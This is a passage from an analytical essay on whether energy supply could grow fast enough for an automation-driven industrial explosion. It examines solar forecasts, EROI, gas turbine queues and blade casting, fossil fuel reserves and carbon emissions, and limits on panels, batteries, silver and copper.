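Some of the national peaks were probably false, too. Germany installed nearly 8 gigawatts of solar in 2012 and less than 2 in 2014, which looked like the end of its boom, but it installed about 15 in 2023. Anyone fitting a curve during a lull can easily mistake a change of policy for a natural limit.

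These rates are still far below those of an industrial explosion. Doubling every two years means adding 41% of total supply in the first year, about 20 times what solar added to world electricity in 2025.

### The record of solar forecasts

Forecasters have often expected solar installations to level off, and for most of this century they were wrong. The next table compares some well-known forecasts with what happened.

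| Source and date | Figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2009 | 244 GW of solar capacity by 2030 | Passed in 2016 |
| Greenpeace, 2009 | 921 GW of solar capacity by 2030 | Passed by 2022 |
| IEA, 2021 | 630 GW of new solar a year by 2030 | 634 GW in 2025 |
| BloombergNEF, 2025 | 649 GW of new solar in 2026 | 556 GW now expected |

For its 2009 figure, the IEA assumed that governments would adopt no new policies. Its 2021 figure was the pace it thought the world would need to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, so neither was an ordinary prediction. Solar reached the net-zero pace five years early. Even Greenpeace, which had good reason to be optimistic about solar, set its figure far too low.

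The latest forecast error was an overestimate. In December 2025 BloombergNEF expected the first annual fall in solar installations in its records, according to Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (2025), and the fall now looks much larger. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) reports that Chinese installations are likely to drop by 37%, because developers no longer receive fixed payments and must compete in auctions. Solar farms from Asia to Brazil also produce more power at midday than they can sell. Installations are falling for lack of profitable customers, even though factories could make more panels.

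Past forecasts of solar growth were too low, which is a good reason to distrust another flat forecast. It is weaker evidence that solar could grow fast enough for an industrial explosion, because the growth that forecasters underestimated was a doubling about every three years from a tiny base. At that pace, solar output would take about 18 years to match today's total primary energy supply.

### Net energy

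The net-energy argument concerns what is left after the energy industry has met its own needs. A source's energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy it delivers over its lifetime divided by the energy people spend on building, running and maintaining it. The share left for other uses is

1 − 1/EROI.

At an EROI of 20, society keeps 95% of the energy it produces. It keeps 90% at an EROI of 10, half at 2 and nothing at 1. Halving the EROI from 20 to 10 therefore makes little difference, but halving it from 3 to 1.5 would cut the share society keeps from two thirds to one third. The ecologist Charles Hall, who developed the idea, argues that a complex society needs an EROI well above 1, because the surplus has to support everything from roads to hospitals.

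Some estimates put solar power below that level. Weissbach and colleagues (2013), in *Energy intensities, EROIs, and energy payback times of electricity generating power plants*, calculated an EROI of about 4 for solar panels in Germany, or 1.6 with storage and spare capacity included. They thought a modern economy needed about 7. If they were right, a solar economy could barely sustain itself, let alone double every two years.

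Their result depended on a cloudy country and on panels that took much more energy to make than today's. Today's panels repay that energy in about a year. Raugei, Leccisi and Fthenakis found in *What Are the Energy and Environmental Impacts of Adding Battery Storage to Photovoltaics?* (2020) that lithium batteries lengthened a solar farm's energy payback time by only 7% to 30%. A system that repaid its energy in 1.3 years and lasted 25 years would have an EROI of about 19. Replacing the batteries or storing power for a dark winter would lower the EROI, but even an EROI of 10 would leave 90% of the output for other uses.

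Rapid growth uses much more of the surplus because, as Shulman describes, plants take energy to build before they produce any. With an energy payback time of 1.3 years and a doubling every two years, about 45% of all output would go into building more plants. Net energy therefore limits how fast a solar economy could grow but does not prevent it from supporting itself.

### What full automation would change

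All this history comes from economies that were short of workers and whose demand for energy grew slowly. World energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. If a source that provides 10% of the total grows by 30% in a year, it adds 3% of the total, which is more than the entire 2025 increase. It can keep growing at that rate only by forcing older plants to close. This is probably a large part of why the growth of new energy sources slows.

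Solar is already close to that point in electricity, where it met 75% of the growth in demand in 2025, according to Argus Media. It has more room in energy as a whole, where IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* puts its share of demand growth at just over 25%.

If an economy doubled its energy use every two years, an energy source could grow by 41% a year without displacing any other. Kramer and Haigh's rule and Smil's point about sunk investment would then be much weaker arguments against fast growth. After a tenfold expansion, today's fossil-fuel equipment could keep running and still supply only a tenth of the energy.

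Automation would also ease the shortage of labour and capital, because machines that built more machines would increase the supply of both. The world invests roughly 3% of its income in energy, and without such machines a government that wants to invest much more has to take workers and materials from something else.

Solar's growth supports this reply less than it seems to. Panel makers could double their output every three years partly because they bought glass, aluminium and machinery from a far larger economy, where their orders were a small share of demand. If energy supply as a whole doubled every two years, those suppliers would have to double their output as well. Binder's calculation includes this requirement and still gives doubling times of one to two years, before accounting for construction lags. The case for very fast growth therefore depends much more on his model than on solar's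 past growth.

No economy has tested that model, because none has had free labour, so past growth rates do not rule out a two-year doubling under it. But many of the slowdowns had little to do with a shortage of workers. Oil's long boom ended with a price shock, and Chinese solar installations fell after a change in how the government pays for power. More robots would not have prevented either, so similar interruptions could easily add years to the first tenfold increase.

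Cherp and colleagues' comparison of early and late adopters of solar is harder to rebut. Late adopters could buy much cheaper panels and learn from the pioneers' mistakes, but their peak growth was no higher. The researchers think less favourable economic and political conditions cancelled out the benefit of better technology. This may be changing, since installations in the Middle East and Africa grew by 51% in 2025, though only to 23.7 gigawatts. Robots would make equipment cheaper still, but cheaper equipment was not enough to raise peak growth in most late adopters.

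## Gas turbines and fossil fuels: queues, reserves and carbon

Fossil plants generated 57% of the world's electricity in 2025, and the fastest-growing economy in Binder's calculations is one that keeps building them. How many doublings of energy supply they could provide in practice depends on how many turbines factories can build, how much fuel is available, and how much carbon dioxide the world would tolerate.

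The quickest way to increase supply is to run existing fossil fuel plants more. The world has about 2.2 TW of coal plants and 1.9 TW of gas plants. In 2025 they produced an average of 1.20 and 0.80 TW, so about half their capacity stood idle. Owners keep much of it for evening peaks and cold spells. Robot factories would use power around the clock, so these plants could run closer to full capacity. At 80% of capacity they would produce another 1.3 TW, or 35% of today's electricity, though some are too old to run that much or too far from any customer.

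Doubling the world's electricity would then take another 2.4 TW from new plants. Many buyers want gas plants because they are compact and quick to build, but the turbines are hard to buy.

### Why turbine blades are hard to make

A gas turbine in a power plant works much like a jet engine. A compressor squeezes air to about 20 times atmospheric pressure, burners heat it, and the hot gas expands through rows of fixed vanes and rotating blades. The vanes direct the flow, and the blades turn a shaft that drives the compressor and a generator. A large turbine converts about 42% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust to boil water for a steam turbine, which converts about 36% of the remaining energy into electricity and brings the total to 63%.

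Gas turbines are more efficient when the gas is hotter. In the newest machines, the gas reaches the first blades at about 1,600°C, although the blades are made of a nickel alloy that melts at roughly 1,350°C. Air from the compressor cools the blades by flowing through narrow channels inside them and leaving through tiny holes, which spreads a cooler film over the surface. A ceramic coating adds insulation. The blades also have to withstand the force of spinning. At 3,600 turns a minute, a blade 1.3 metres from the centre of the shaft pulls outwards with about 19,000 times its own weight, so a 10-kilogram blade pulls on the rotor with a force equal to the weight of 190 tonnes.

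Hot metal under that load slowly stretches, partly because the small crystals that make up ordinary metal slide past one another. Foundries avoid this by growing the most exposed blades as single crystals. They make a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels, mould wax around it, and coat the wax in a ceramic shell. They then melt out the wax, pour in liquid alloy under vacuum, and slowly lower the mould out of the furnace so that the metal freezes from the bottom up. A narrow spiral at the base lets only one crystal through. Chemicals then dissolve the core, and inspectors X-ray the blade. A stray crystal, or a core that has shifted by a millimetre, can ruin it. Defects are more likely in blades for power plants because they are much larger than those for aircraft.

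In the February interview, which Patel published as *Elon Musk*, Musk said that only three companies cast these parts. The largest are Howmet and Precision Castparts, two American firms that also supply jet engine makers. His count is slightly low, since Mitsubishi Heavy casts some of its own blades and a few smaller foundries exist. But a turbine maker can't switch foundries quickly, because one broken blade could wreck a turbine and it has to test new castings at length before using them. Collison pointed out that Chinese manufacturers, who dominate solar panels, still trail in the most advanced turbines.

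### The queue for turbines

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova (2026) reports that its queue of orders and reservations reached 122 gigawatts at the end of September, nearly double the 62 gigawatts of a year earlier. It expects at least 130 gigawatts by the end of the year.

When that queue stood at 62 gigawatts, only 29 were firm orders and the other 33 were slot reservations, which hold a place on the production schedule, according to Utility Dive's *GE Vernova bullish on electrical infrastructure as turbine backlog grows* (2025). Customers who fear a shortage have reason to reserve more than they will need, and some of those reservations could be dropped if demand for data centres weakened. But buyers are also paying much more, and ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports that GE Vernova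 expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be nearly 50% higher than in 2025. Only about a fifth of its gas customers operate data centres.

GE Vernova signed agreements for 52 gigawatts of gas turbines in the first nine months of 2026, while its queue grew by 39 gigawatts, from 83 to 122. About 13 gigawatts therefore left the queue, mostly as finished turbines, or roughly 17 gigawatts a year. At that rate, the company would take seven years to clear the queue. It plans to reach 24 gigawatts a year by 2028, which would cut the wait to about five years.

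The other two turbine makers are also expanding. Siemens Energy said in late 2025 that it aimed to raise its output from around 20 gigawatts a year to more than 30 by the end of the decade, and Mitsubishi Heavy announced a plan to double its capacity within two years. Howmet is adding casting capacity under long-term contracts with turbine makers. World turbine output is probably about 55 gigawatts a year now, and these plans might raise it to 80 or 90 by 2030.

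That is far too little for an industrial explosion. If new combined-cycle plants ran at 90% of capacity and got a third of their output from steam, supplying the missing 2.4 TW would require about 1.8 TW of gas turbines, which would take 32 years to build at today's rate. If production doubled every year, building them would take about five years. Binder estimates that the first doubling of electricity supply would take four years.

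### Whether the blades are to blame

Musk told Patel that turbines were "sold out through 2030" and that blades and vanes were the cause. The first claim was close to right for GE Vernova, the largest maker. In July, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. But buyers willing to use a less established supplier could get turbines sooner. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility agreed in October 2025 to deliver two 380-megawatt turbines to an American technology company by the end of 2026. A year later, according to ServerNews, Doosan had overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of American gas turbine orders.

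A shortage of blades and vanes explains less of the wait than Musk implies. He says buyers can get every other part 12 to 18 months sooner. If he is right, a turbine due in 2031 would arrive in late 2029 or 2030 if blades and vanes were unlimited. The remaining wait of about three years must have another cause, most likely manufacturers' decision not to build many more factories.

Gas turbine makers have spare cash. GE Vernova returned $5.7 billion to shareholders in the first nine months of 2026, and in October it doubled the limit on its share buybacks to $20 billion. Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026) reports that Siemens Energy nearly doubled its free cash flow before tax to €8.8 billion and announced up to €9 billion of extra buybacks. *Siemens Energy nach dem Rekordjahr* (2026) names gas turbines and grid equipment as the businesses that gained most from rising demand.

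Turbine manufacturers have good reason to be cautious about expanding. The United States connected nearly 60 gigawatts of gas plants in 2002, about as much turbine capacity as the world now makes in a year. Then orders collapsed, and manufacturers spent years with half-empty factories. A company that expects another bust will prefer high prices and a long queue to a factory it may have to close. The boom also shows that manufacturers can raise turbine output quickly when they want to, even with human workers.

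### Waiting time and build time

The waiting time for a product is the queue's length divided by the rate at which it clears. This can be much longer than the build time, which is how long a factory needs to make the product once it starts. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, by Binder's estimate, but customers wait years for one. He leaves backlogs for turbines, transformers and aircraft out of his growth model and counts only the time needed to make and install them.

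In an economy that is already growing steadily, a queue for gas turbines doesn't by itself slow the growth in deliveries. A customer in the queue has paid a deposit but committed no steel, so the materials are free for other uses. If every buyer ordered five years ahead and turbine factories doubled their output each year, deliveries would still double each year.

Backlogs also shrink quickly once output grows. If GE Vernova made 17 gigawatts of turbines in the first year and doubled its production each year, it would make 119 gigawatts in three years and clear nearly all of today's queue.

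Leaving them out is harder to defend for the first few years. A long queue shows that an industry is too small to meet demand, and enlarging this one takes time. A new foundry needs buildings and vacuum furnaces, then months of trial castings before enough of them pass inspection. Binder's tables group foundries only by broad class of metal, so his search for the fastest transition could let blade-making expand as fast as much simpler work, such as casting brass fittings.

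He also assumes that the economy invests wherever growth is fastest. Today's turbine makers don't invest this way, and robots alone would not change that. A new competitor could, and Musk expects SpaceX and Tesla to make their own blades. Adding the full five-year queue to Binder's four-year doubling would overstate the delay, because turbines already on order will arrive in the meantime. Adding a year or two seems reasonable if the economy relies on gas turbines.

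### Other ways to burn fuel

Buyers who can't wait for a large turbine are already turning to other machines. Musk says xAI had to "gang together a whole bunch of turbines" to get the gigawatt it needed for its data centres. A large combined-cycle plant reaches about 63% efficiency. The next table gives typical figures for the main choices.

| Machine | Size of one unit | Efficiency | Main drawback |
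|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-derived gas turbine | 30–60 MW | 38–42% | Needs the same kind of blades as jet engines |
| Piston engine | 5–20 MW | 45–50% | More units to maintain |
| Fuel cell | Under 1 MW | 50–60% | Cells need replacing after about five years |
| Coal-fired steam plant | 600–1,000 MW | 40–45% | More than twice the carbon dioxide of gas |

Aircraft-derived turbines arrive quickly because the engines already exist, and some suppliers rebuild ones that airlines have retired. They are a poor basis for growth because new ones compete for the same scarce castings as other gas turbines. Fuel cells don't need these castings, since they turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction rather than with moving blades. But the largest maker, Bloom Energy, planned to reach only two gigawatts of annual production capacity by the end of 2026.

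Piston engines and coal plants are more promising because neither needs single-crystal castings. An engine's cylinders cool between bursts of flame, and steam turbines run at about 600°C, which special steels can withstand. China added roughly 80 gigawatts of coal plants in 2006.

Car factories make more than 70 million combustion engines a year. If each ran steadily at 30 kilowatts, well below its maximum, one year's production could supply 2.1 TW, more than half of today's electricity. This would be a poor source of power now because the engines waste about two-thirds of their fuel and might wear out within a year. Their short life would matter much less in an economy that doubled every year or two. Fossil generation could therefore grow very fast without advanced turbines if there were enough fuel.

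### How much fuel is left

Supplying the extra electricity for one doubling would take about 5.6 TW of extra gas, assuming existing gas plants ran at 80% of capacity and new combined-cycle plants supplied 2.4 TW. That is more than the 4.8 TW of gas the world now uses for all purposes, so wells and pipelines would have to more than double along with the turbines.

The next table gives Binder's estimates of the remaining oil, gas and coal, and how long each would last at 2025 rates of use and at ten times those rates. The quantities are recoverable resources, which include deposits that are not profitable to extract today.

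| Fuel | Already extracted | Recoverable | Years at today's use | Years at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, billion barrels | 1,572 | 1,500 | 41 | 4 |
| Gas, trillion cubic metres | 150 | 790 | 190 | 19 |
| Coal, billion tonnes | 400 | Over 10,000 | 1,100 | 110 |

Coal looks less abundant if the estimate includes only proved reserves, the deposits that companies know they can extract at a profit. These total 1,055 billion tonnes, enough for about 12 years at ten times today's use.

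Binder asks how much fuel it would take to build a larger economy. He starts with the oil used to make today's buildings and machines. Investment has averaged about 25% of world output, and the industries that supply it use 1.5 to 2 times as much energy per dollar as the economy as a whole. Multiplying these gives 38% to 50% of all oil burned. He settles on about a third, or 500 billion barrels, presumably because much of what people built has since worn out.

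A second copy of today's economy would therefore take another 500 billion barrels, or 700 to 1,000 billion once he adds transport and other uses during construction. A fivefold economy would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, about twice the oil that is left. He concludes that oil could support only one doubling, and that a tenfold economy using today's methods would be impossible under any assumptions about oil resources.

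This probably overstates the oil needed, because it assumes future construction will use oil as construction did over the past century. The world's capital stock is worth roughly 14 years of investment at the present rate. If investment accounts for 40% of the 36.5 billion barrels burned each year, replacing the whole stock would take about 200 billion barrels rather than 500 billion. With Binder's allowance for other uses, an economy five times as large would need 1,100 to 1,600 billion barrels, which is close to all the oil that remains, and one ten times as large would still need far more than that remaining supply.

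Gas would last longer than oil because people have extracted only 16% of it. By the same method, Binder finds that an economy five times today's size would need about 300 trillion cubic metres and one ten times the size about 675 trillion, which would bring total extraction to 88% of the original supply. He puts the practical limit at eight to ten times today's economy. By his figures, only oil would run short at about a doubling of the economy, although he writes at one point that oil and gas together can't support more than that.

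Costs would rise well before either fuel ran out. Binder expects the equipment needed per barrel of oil to roughly double by the time the economy has doubled. The equipment needed for gas would double by the time the economy had grown fivefold, and triple or quadruple by the time it had grown tenfold. Coal would become more expensive as mining moved underground. American surface mines produce 29 tonnes per miner-hour, compared with 2.4 in deep Appalachian mines. Robots would remove most of that difference in labour cost, but not the cost of the tunnels and machinery.

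An oil shortage would have little direct effect on electricity, since oil supplies only 2% of it. It would mainly affect trucks, mining machines and chemical plants. Electric motors could replace most of the engines. Factories can also make liquid fuel from coal or gas, as South Africa has done since the 1950s, though the process wastes much of the energy. With coal as a substitute for oil, fossil fuels could physically support roughly a tenfold increase in energy supply for a few decades. A hundredfold increase would use up even the full coal resource in about four years.

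### The carbon dioxide from tenfold growth

Each fuel releases a fairly fixed amount of carbon dioxide per unit of energy. Burning coal releases about 95 million tonnes per exajoule, oil 73 million and gas 56 million. The world used about 167 exajoules of coal, 202 of oil and 151 of gas in 2025, which gives

167 × 0.095 + 202 × 0.073 + 151 × 0.056 ≈ 39 billion tonnes.

Ten times today's use, with the same mix of fuels, would release about 390 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. This assumes that current use releases about 39 billion tonnes. Published counts are slightly lower, at about 38 billion, mainly because some oil and gas is made into plastic instead of being burned.

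About 45% of carbon dioxide emissions stay in the air, while oceans and plants absorb the rest. Every 7.8 billion tonnes that stays in the air raises the concentration by one part per million (ppm). Tenfold fossil fuel use would emit 390 billion tonnes a year, adding about 22 ppm annually (390 × 0.45 / 7.8). The concentration is now about 430 ppm, compared with 280 before industrialisation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted warms the planet by about 0.45°C.

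The next table applies these figures to an economy that doubles its fossil fuel use every two years until it reaches ten times today's level, then stays there for a decade.

| Period | Carbon dioxide released, billion tonnes | Concentration at the end, ppm | Added warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth to 10 times, 6.6 years | 1,010 | 490 | 0.5°C |
| Next 10 years at that level | 3,900 | 715 | 1.8°C |

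The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C, so total warming would reach roughly 3.7°C in under 17 years. The real concentration would probably be higher, because oceans absorb carbon too slowly to keep up with such rapid emissions. For the same reason, some of the warming might arrive later than the table suggests.

Equipment on a power plant's chimney can capture about 90% of its carbon dioxide. Even if every user of fossil fuel managed that, an economy ten times the size of today's would still emit as much as the world does now. It would also have to bury 350 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Compressed to a dense fluid, that would fill about 500 cubic kilometres, more than 80 times the volume of oil the world produces in a year.

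Using fossil fuels only to get started would still do harm, but much less than a decade at tenfold use. If the world doubled its fossil fuel use for five years and then returned to today's level, it would emit an extra 195 billion tonnes, adding about 11 ppm and less than 0.1°C of warming. An economy could therefore use coal and gas to power the first doubling while it built the factories for another energy source. The risk is that the owners of the new plants would want to keep running them, as Smil found that owners of older fossil equipment did.

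## Solar panels and batteries: factories, storage and materials

Solar power is the most likely source to take over after coal and gas power a first doubling of supply, because factories can already make far more panels than customers buy. Battery production is growing even faster. Whether panels and batteries could supply ten or a hundred times today's electricity depends largely on how much storage they would need and on the supply of a few scarce metals.

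### From quartz to panel

Panel making starts with quartz, a mineral made of silicon and oxygen. Furnaces heat it with carbon to about 2,000°C, and the carbon removes the oxygen as carbon monoxide. The remaining silicon is about 99% pure, which is enough for alloys but not for solar cells.

Chemical plants purify silicon by turning it into trichlorosilane, a liquid they can distil. They then feed the vapour and hydrogen into a reactor that holds thin silicon rods at about 1,100°C, and pure silicon, called polysilicon, builds up on the rods over several days. This step uses a lot of energy because the glowing rods constantly lose heat to the reactor's cooled walls. A newer process grows the silicon as small granules and uses less than a third as much electricity, but still makes only a minority of the supply.

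Next, a furnace melts the polysilicon and a machine draws a single crystal out of the melt at a millimetre or two a minute. Diamond-coated wire slices the crystal into wafers about 0.13 mm thick, turning almost a third of the silicon into dust. Cell factories add the layers that separate electric charges, and they print fine silver lines to carry the current. Module factories wire the cells together and seal them behind glass.

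The next table gives rough figures for modern Chinese factories, which use about two grams of polysilicon per watt of panel.

| Step | Electricity, kWh per watt | Time for one batch |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz to crude silicon | 0.03 | Hours |
| Crude silicon to polysilicon | 0.11 | 4–5 days |
| Polysilicon to crystal | 0.05 | 2–3 days |
| Crystal to wafers | 0.01 | Hours |
| Wafers to cells | 0.05 | Hours |
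| Cells to finished panel | 0.01 | Under an hour |
| Total | 0.26 | |

Purifying the silicon and growing the crystal take about 60% of the electricity and nearly all of the time. For the panels installed in 2025, the six steps used only about 0.6% of the world's electricity. Making the glass, aluminium frames, mounts and cables takes additional energy.

Polysilicon plants are also the slowest part of the chain to build. A Chinese plant takes about 12 to 18 months, while a module factory can open in six. But the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives into the United States* (2026) reports that world polysilicon production has grown by more than 270% since 2020. That means production doubled roughly every two to two and a half years, with human workers. Handmer gives the same doubling time for the solar industry as a whole, so polysilicon has not held back the rest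 of the chain.

### Idle factories

The IEA expected the world's panel factories to be able to make more than 1,100 GW a year by the end of 2024. *Trends in PV Applications 2026* (2026), a survey by the agency's solar research programme, IEA PVPS, gives the highest count of installations in 2025, about 690 GW. At least a third of the factories' capacity therefore stood idle. Polysilicon makers had also stockpiled 400,000 tons by the end of 2024, according to the White House. That is enough for about 200 GW of panels.

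Annual solar installations stopped growing in 2026. The IEA and BloombergNEF expect about 550 GW, and the trade body SolarPower Europe forecast 612 GW, according to pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW*. The consultancy Intertek CEA is more optimistic, judging by the title of *Global solar nears 650 GW in 2026* (2026).

China accounts for almost all of the fall. Its installations dropped by almost 55% in the first nine months of the year, according to *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026). That comparison exaggerates the decline, because Chinese developers had rushed to finish projects before new pricing rules took effect in June 2025. PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025* shows that China installed 237 of that year's 378 GW in the first five months. BloombergNEF's figures in Joule Post imply that installations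 outside China will rise by 15% in 2026, from 272 to 313 GW.

The total stock of panels is still growing quickly. Adding 556 GW to the 2,960 GW that IEA PVPS counted at the end of 2025 would increase the stock by 19%, a rate that would double it in about four years. Øvrebø reports that both the IEA and BloombergNEF expect installations to grow again from 2027, but only to about their 2025 level by 2030, so the stock's percentage growth rate would fall each year.

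Idle factories have pushed prices down. European buyers pay an average of €0.114 per watt for one common type of panel, and Joule Post found some quotes near €0.08 as distributors cleared their stock. Kizhakedath (2026) reports in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* that the cost of building large solar farms fell in 2025 for the fifteenth year running. Low panel prices leave manufacturers little money or reason to expand, but an economy that wanted much more solar power could start by running its idle factories.

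### How much power a year of panels adds

Counts of solar installations differ by more than a third, but they give similar estimates of average power. The lowest count for 2025 is 510 GW, which gives 77 GW of average power at a capacity factor of about 15%. IEA PVPS counts 690 GW. Because it counts more capacity for the same electricity, the matching capacity factor is about 12%, which gives 83 GW.

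A year's panels therefore add about 80 GW of average power. pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) reports that solar's increase in output in 2025 was the largest on record for any energy source, excluding rebounds from economic shocks.

At 80 GW added a year, solar output would level off at about 2 TW, because panels wear out after about 25 years. If panels never wore out, they would still take 46 years to match today's electricity supply and about 240 years to match today's primary energy. Even replacing today's fossil fuels would need more factories.

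If panel makers doubled their output every year, however, they would need just under five years to install the 25 TW that would double the world's electricity, close to Binder's estimate of four years for the first doubling.

### Tariffs and American factories

China makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and over 90% of its polysilicon, wafers and cells. The IEA warned in 2025 that solar supply chains remained highly concentrated there, RTÉ reported. The United States had half of the world's polysilicon capacity in 2005 but less than 2% in 2024, and it imports almost all its wafers and cells.

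On 4 December 2026 the American government began charging a 15% tariff on imported panels and enforcing a minimum price of $0.38 per watt. According to Joule Post's *US Solar Module Price Floor Hits US$0.38 per Watt* (2026), an importer who pays $0.25 per watt for a panel owes another $0.13 if documents show that its first American buyer will pay at least the minimum. Without the documents, the importer owes the full $0.38. With the tariff, the panel costs about $0.42 per watt in the first case and $0.67 in the second.

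American prices had already risen to about three times the European level before the measures began. The difference of about 25 cents per watt adds a lot to the cost of solar farms, which are built for $0.80 to $1.60 per watt. American installations had fallen by 13.8% in 2025, to 43.1 GW, according to pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026).

The government hopes higher prices will bring factories back. Companies that commit to start building one by January 2029 can import equipment and some solar products without these duties. The tariffs may work, but they make solar power more expensive in the meantime. They can't stop an automated economy from making panels, but they could easily delay the first American doubling, because the country would have to build its own supply chain first.

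Musk wants Tesla and SpaceX to make 100 GW of solar cells a year, more than twice what the United States installed in 2025. Most of the visible progress so far is in buying equipment. In March 2026, Tesla was in talks to buy $2.9 billion of equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to *Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips* (Rogelberg, 2026). SpaceX has since ordered cell-making equipment from the German company Singulus, according to the trade site PV Tech.

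The Tesla deal shows how cheap this equipment is. Even if $2.9 billion bought only half the planned capacity, the machines would cost less than six cents per watt of annual production, and they would last for years. Buildings, polysilicon and permits would add to that, but cell-making machines are not the main expense in expanding solar power.

### Storing power for the night

Supplying one terawatt (TW) of solar power day and night would require panels with a total rating of about 7 TW and batteries that hold nearly 16 terawatt-hours (TWh). Panels produce most of their power in about ten hours, so the batteries would have to deliver a terawatt for the other 14, or 14 TWh. The extra capacity allows for losses.

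Battery makers produce roughly 2 TWh a year. More than half goes into vehicles and about a quarter into grid storage. If all of it went into storage, making enough batteries to supply one terawatt through the night would take seven years. Making the panels for that terawatt would take 14 years at the 2025 rate. Panel production is therefore the tighter limit, unless most batteries keep going into vehicles.

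The batteries and panels are closer in cost. At $70 per kilowatt-hour, 14 TWh of battery packs would cost about $1 trillion, and the panels would cost nearly as much at European prices.

Battery factories also have spare capacity. The IEA put the world's manufacturing capacity at about 3 TWh a year in 2024, roughly three times demand. Grid storage doubled every 17 months in the ten years to 2025, about twice as fast as solar. It kept growing in 2026. US storage reached 55.7 GW in September, according to Joule Post, and Kizhakedath reports that Chinese investment in storage was rising even as solar installations fell.

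The next table shows the storage needed for one night, how long today's battery industry would take to make it, and how much lithium it would contain. It assumes 0.1 kilograms of lithium per kilowatt-hour.

| Steady solar supply | Storage for one night, TWh | Years of battery production | Lithium, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TW | 14 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Today's electricity | 52 | 26 | 5 |
| 10 times today's electricity | 520 | 260 | 52 |
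| 100 times today's electricity | 5,200 | 2,600 | 520 |

The number of years needed could be lower, because production could grow. If it doubled every year, battery makers would need just under four years to build enough storage to meet today's electricity demand through the night.

Lithium is a firmer limit. Batteries for a solar supply of 22 times today's electricity would use up the world's known lithium resources of about 115 million tonnes, even if no lithium went into cars. Sodium batteries avoid this limit. They are heavier for the same energy, but weight matters little in stationary storage. Chinese companies already sell them and have connected some to the grid. A solar economy could therefore grow tenfold with today's lithium batteries but would need sodium, iron or another common material to grow a hundredfold.

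In his growth rate for solar power, Binder assumes batteries that can run at full power for four hours. A reader objected in a comment on the first article in his series that four hours is "not nearly enough" for reliable electricity. Binder agreed, added that batteries can be expensive, and pointed to his later design, which uses iron-air batteries.

How much this matters depends on the size of the batteries relative to the panels. At a good site, panels average 25% of their rated power. A battery that could supply the full rated power for four hours would therefore store 16 hours of average output, enough to last the night. A battery that stored only four hours of average output would fall far short.

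In that second case, Binder's results give a rough idea of how far extra storage would slow growth. Four hours of batteries cut the growth rate from 0.68 a year to 0.45. If every further hour of batteries costs the same, 14 hours would cut it to about 0.24, with a doubling time of nearly three years. That would be too slow for the fastest forecasts of an industrial explosion, although the economy would still grow tenfold in under ten years.

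Some industries could avoid storage by stopping at night, but they would need 2.4 times as many machines to produce in ten hours what they could otherwise produce in 24. Since a night's storage costs about $1,000 per kilowatt, stopping makes sense only for machines that cost less than about $700 per kilowatt of power they use. Chinese electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, cost a few hundred dollars per kilowatt, so it could make sense to stop them at night, but most factories would do better to buy batteries.

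### Winter and cloudy weeks

Storing summer sunlight for winter is far harder. If solar output rises and falls smoothly over the year by a fraction *a* above and below its average, the storage needed for a steady supply is

*a* × 8,766 hours / π,

since there are 8,766 hours in a year. In Germany *a* is about 0.7, so a steady terawatt would need nearly 2,000 hours of storage, or about 2,000 TWh. That is 140 times as much as it needs for the night and a thousand years of today's battery production.

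Building extra panels and wasting some of their summer output is much cheaper. German panels produce about 30% of their average output in midwinter, so Germany would need 3.3 times as many. In a desert near the tropics, midwinter output is about 85% of the average, and 18% more panels would be enough. Robot factories don't have to be where people live, so there would be a strong reason to move solar-powered industry to sunnier places.

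Cloudy weeks can happen almost anywhere. If panels made only a third of their usual power for a week, supplying a steady terawatt would take 112 TWh from storage, eight times as much as supplying it overnight. The extra batteries would sit idle for most of the year, which would be a poor use of materials.

Old fossil-fuel plants could provide the backup at first. The world's coal and gas plants have a combined capacity of 4.1 TW, slightly more than average electricity use. Running them for three weeks a year would take only about 6% of the fuel needed to run them all year. But they could back up only the first doubling or so. A solar economy ten times larger would need more backup plants, wind or nuclear power, long transmission lines, or factories that could slow down in bad weather.

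### Silver and copper

Silicon is the second most common element in the Earth's crust, but the fine lines that collect current from a silicon solar cell are usually made of silver. Manufacturers use roughly 10 milligrams of silver per watt. In 2025 they used between 6,000 and 7,000 tonnes, about a quarter of the silver mined worldwide.

At that rate, the world's silver reserves of about 640,000 tonnes would be enough for at most 64 TW of panels with today's cells. These would supply an average of 8 to 10 TW, about half of today's primary energy supply.

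Copper is the obvious substitute for silver because it conducts almost as well and costs far less. It is harder to use, though, because copper atoms can drift into the silicon and trap charges that would otherwise become current. Manufacturers prevent this with a thin barrier, often nickel, and deposit the copper from a liquid bath. The Chinese company Aiko already sells silver-free panels made roughly this way, so switching to copper requires new production lines but not a new kind of cell.

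Most of the copper in a solar farm is in its cables, inverters and transformers, which contain 3 to 5 kilograms per kilowatt of panels. If all 980 million tonnes of known copper reserves went into solar farms, they could supply roughly ten times today's electricity. Aluminium could replace most of the copper. Aluminium cables are thicker but lighter, and Binder puts aluminium-wound transformers at about 1.3 times the size of copper ones.

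### Rare elements in thin-film panels

Binder's own solar power system, built around perovskite film, uses about a thirtieth as much copper per unit of average power, but it needs elements that silicon panels don't. The next table shows how much average power the system could supply before using up each element's reserves, calculated from his estimates.

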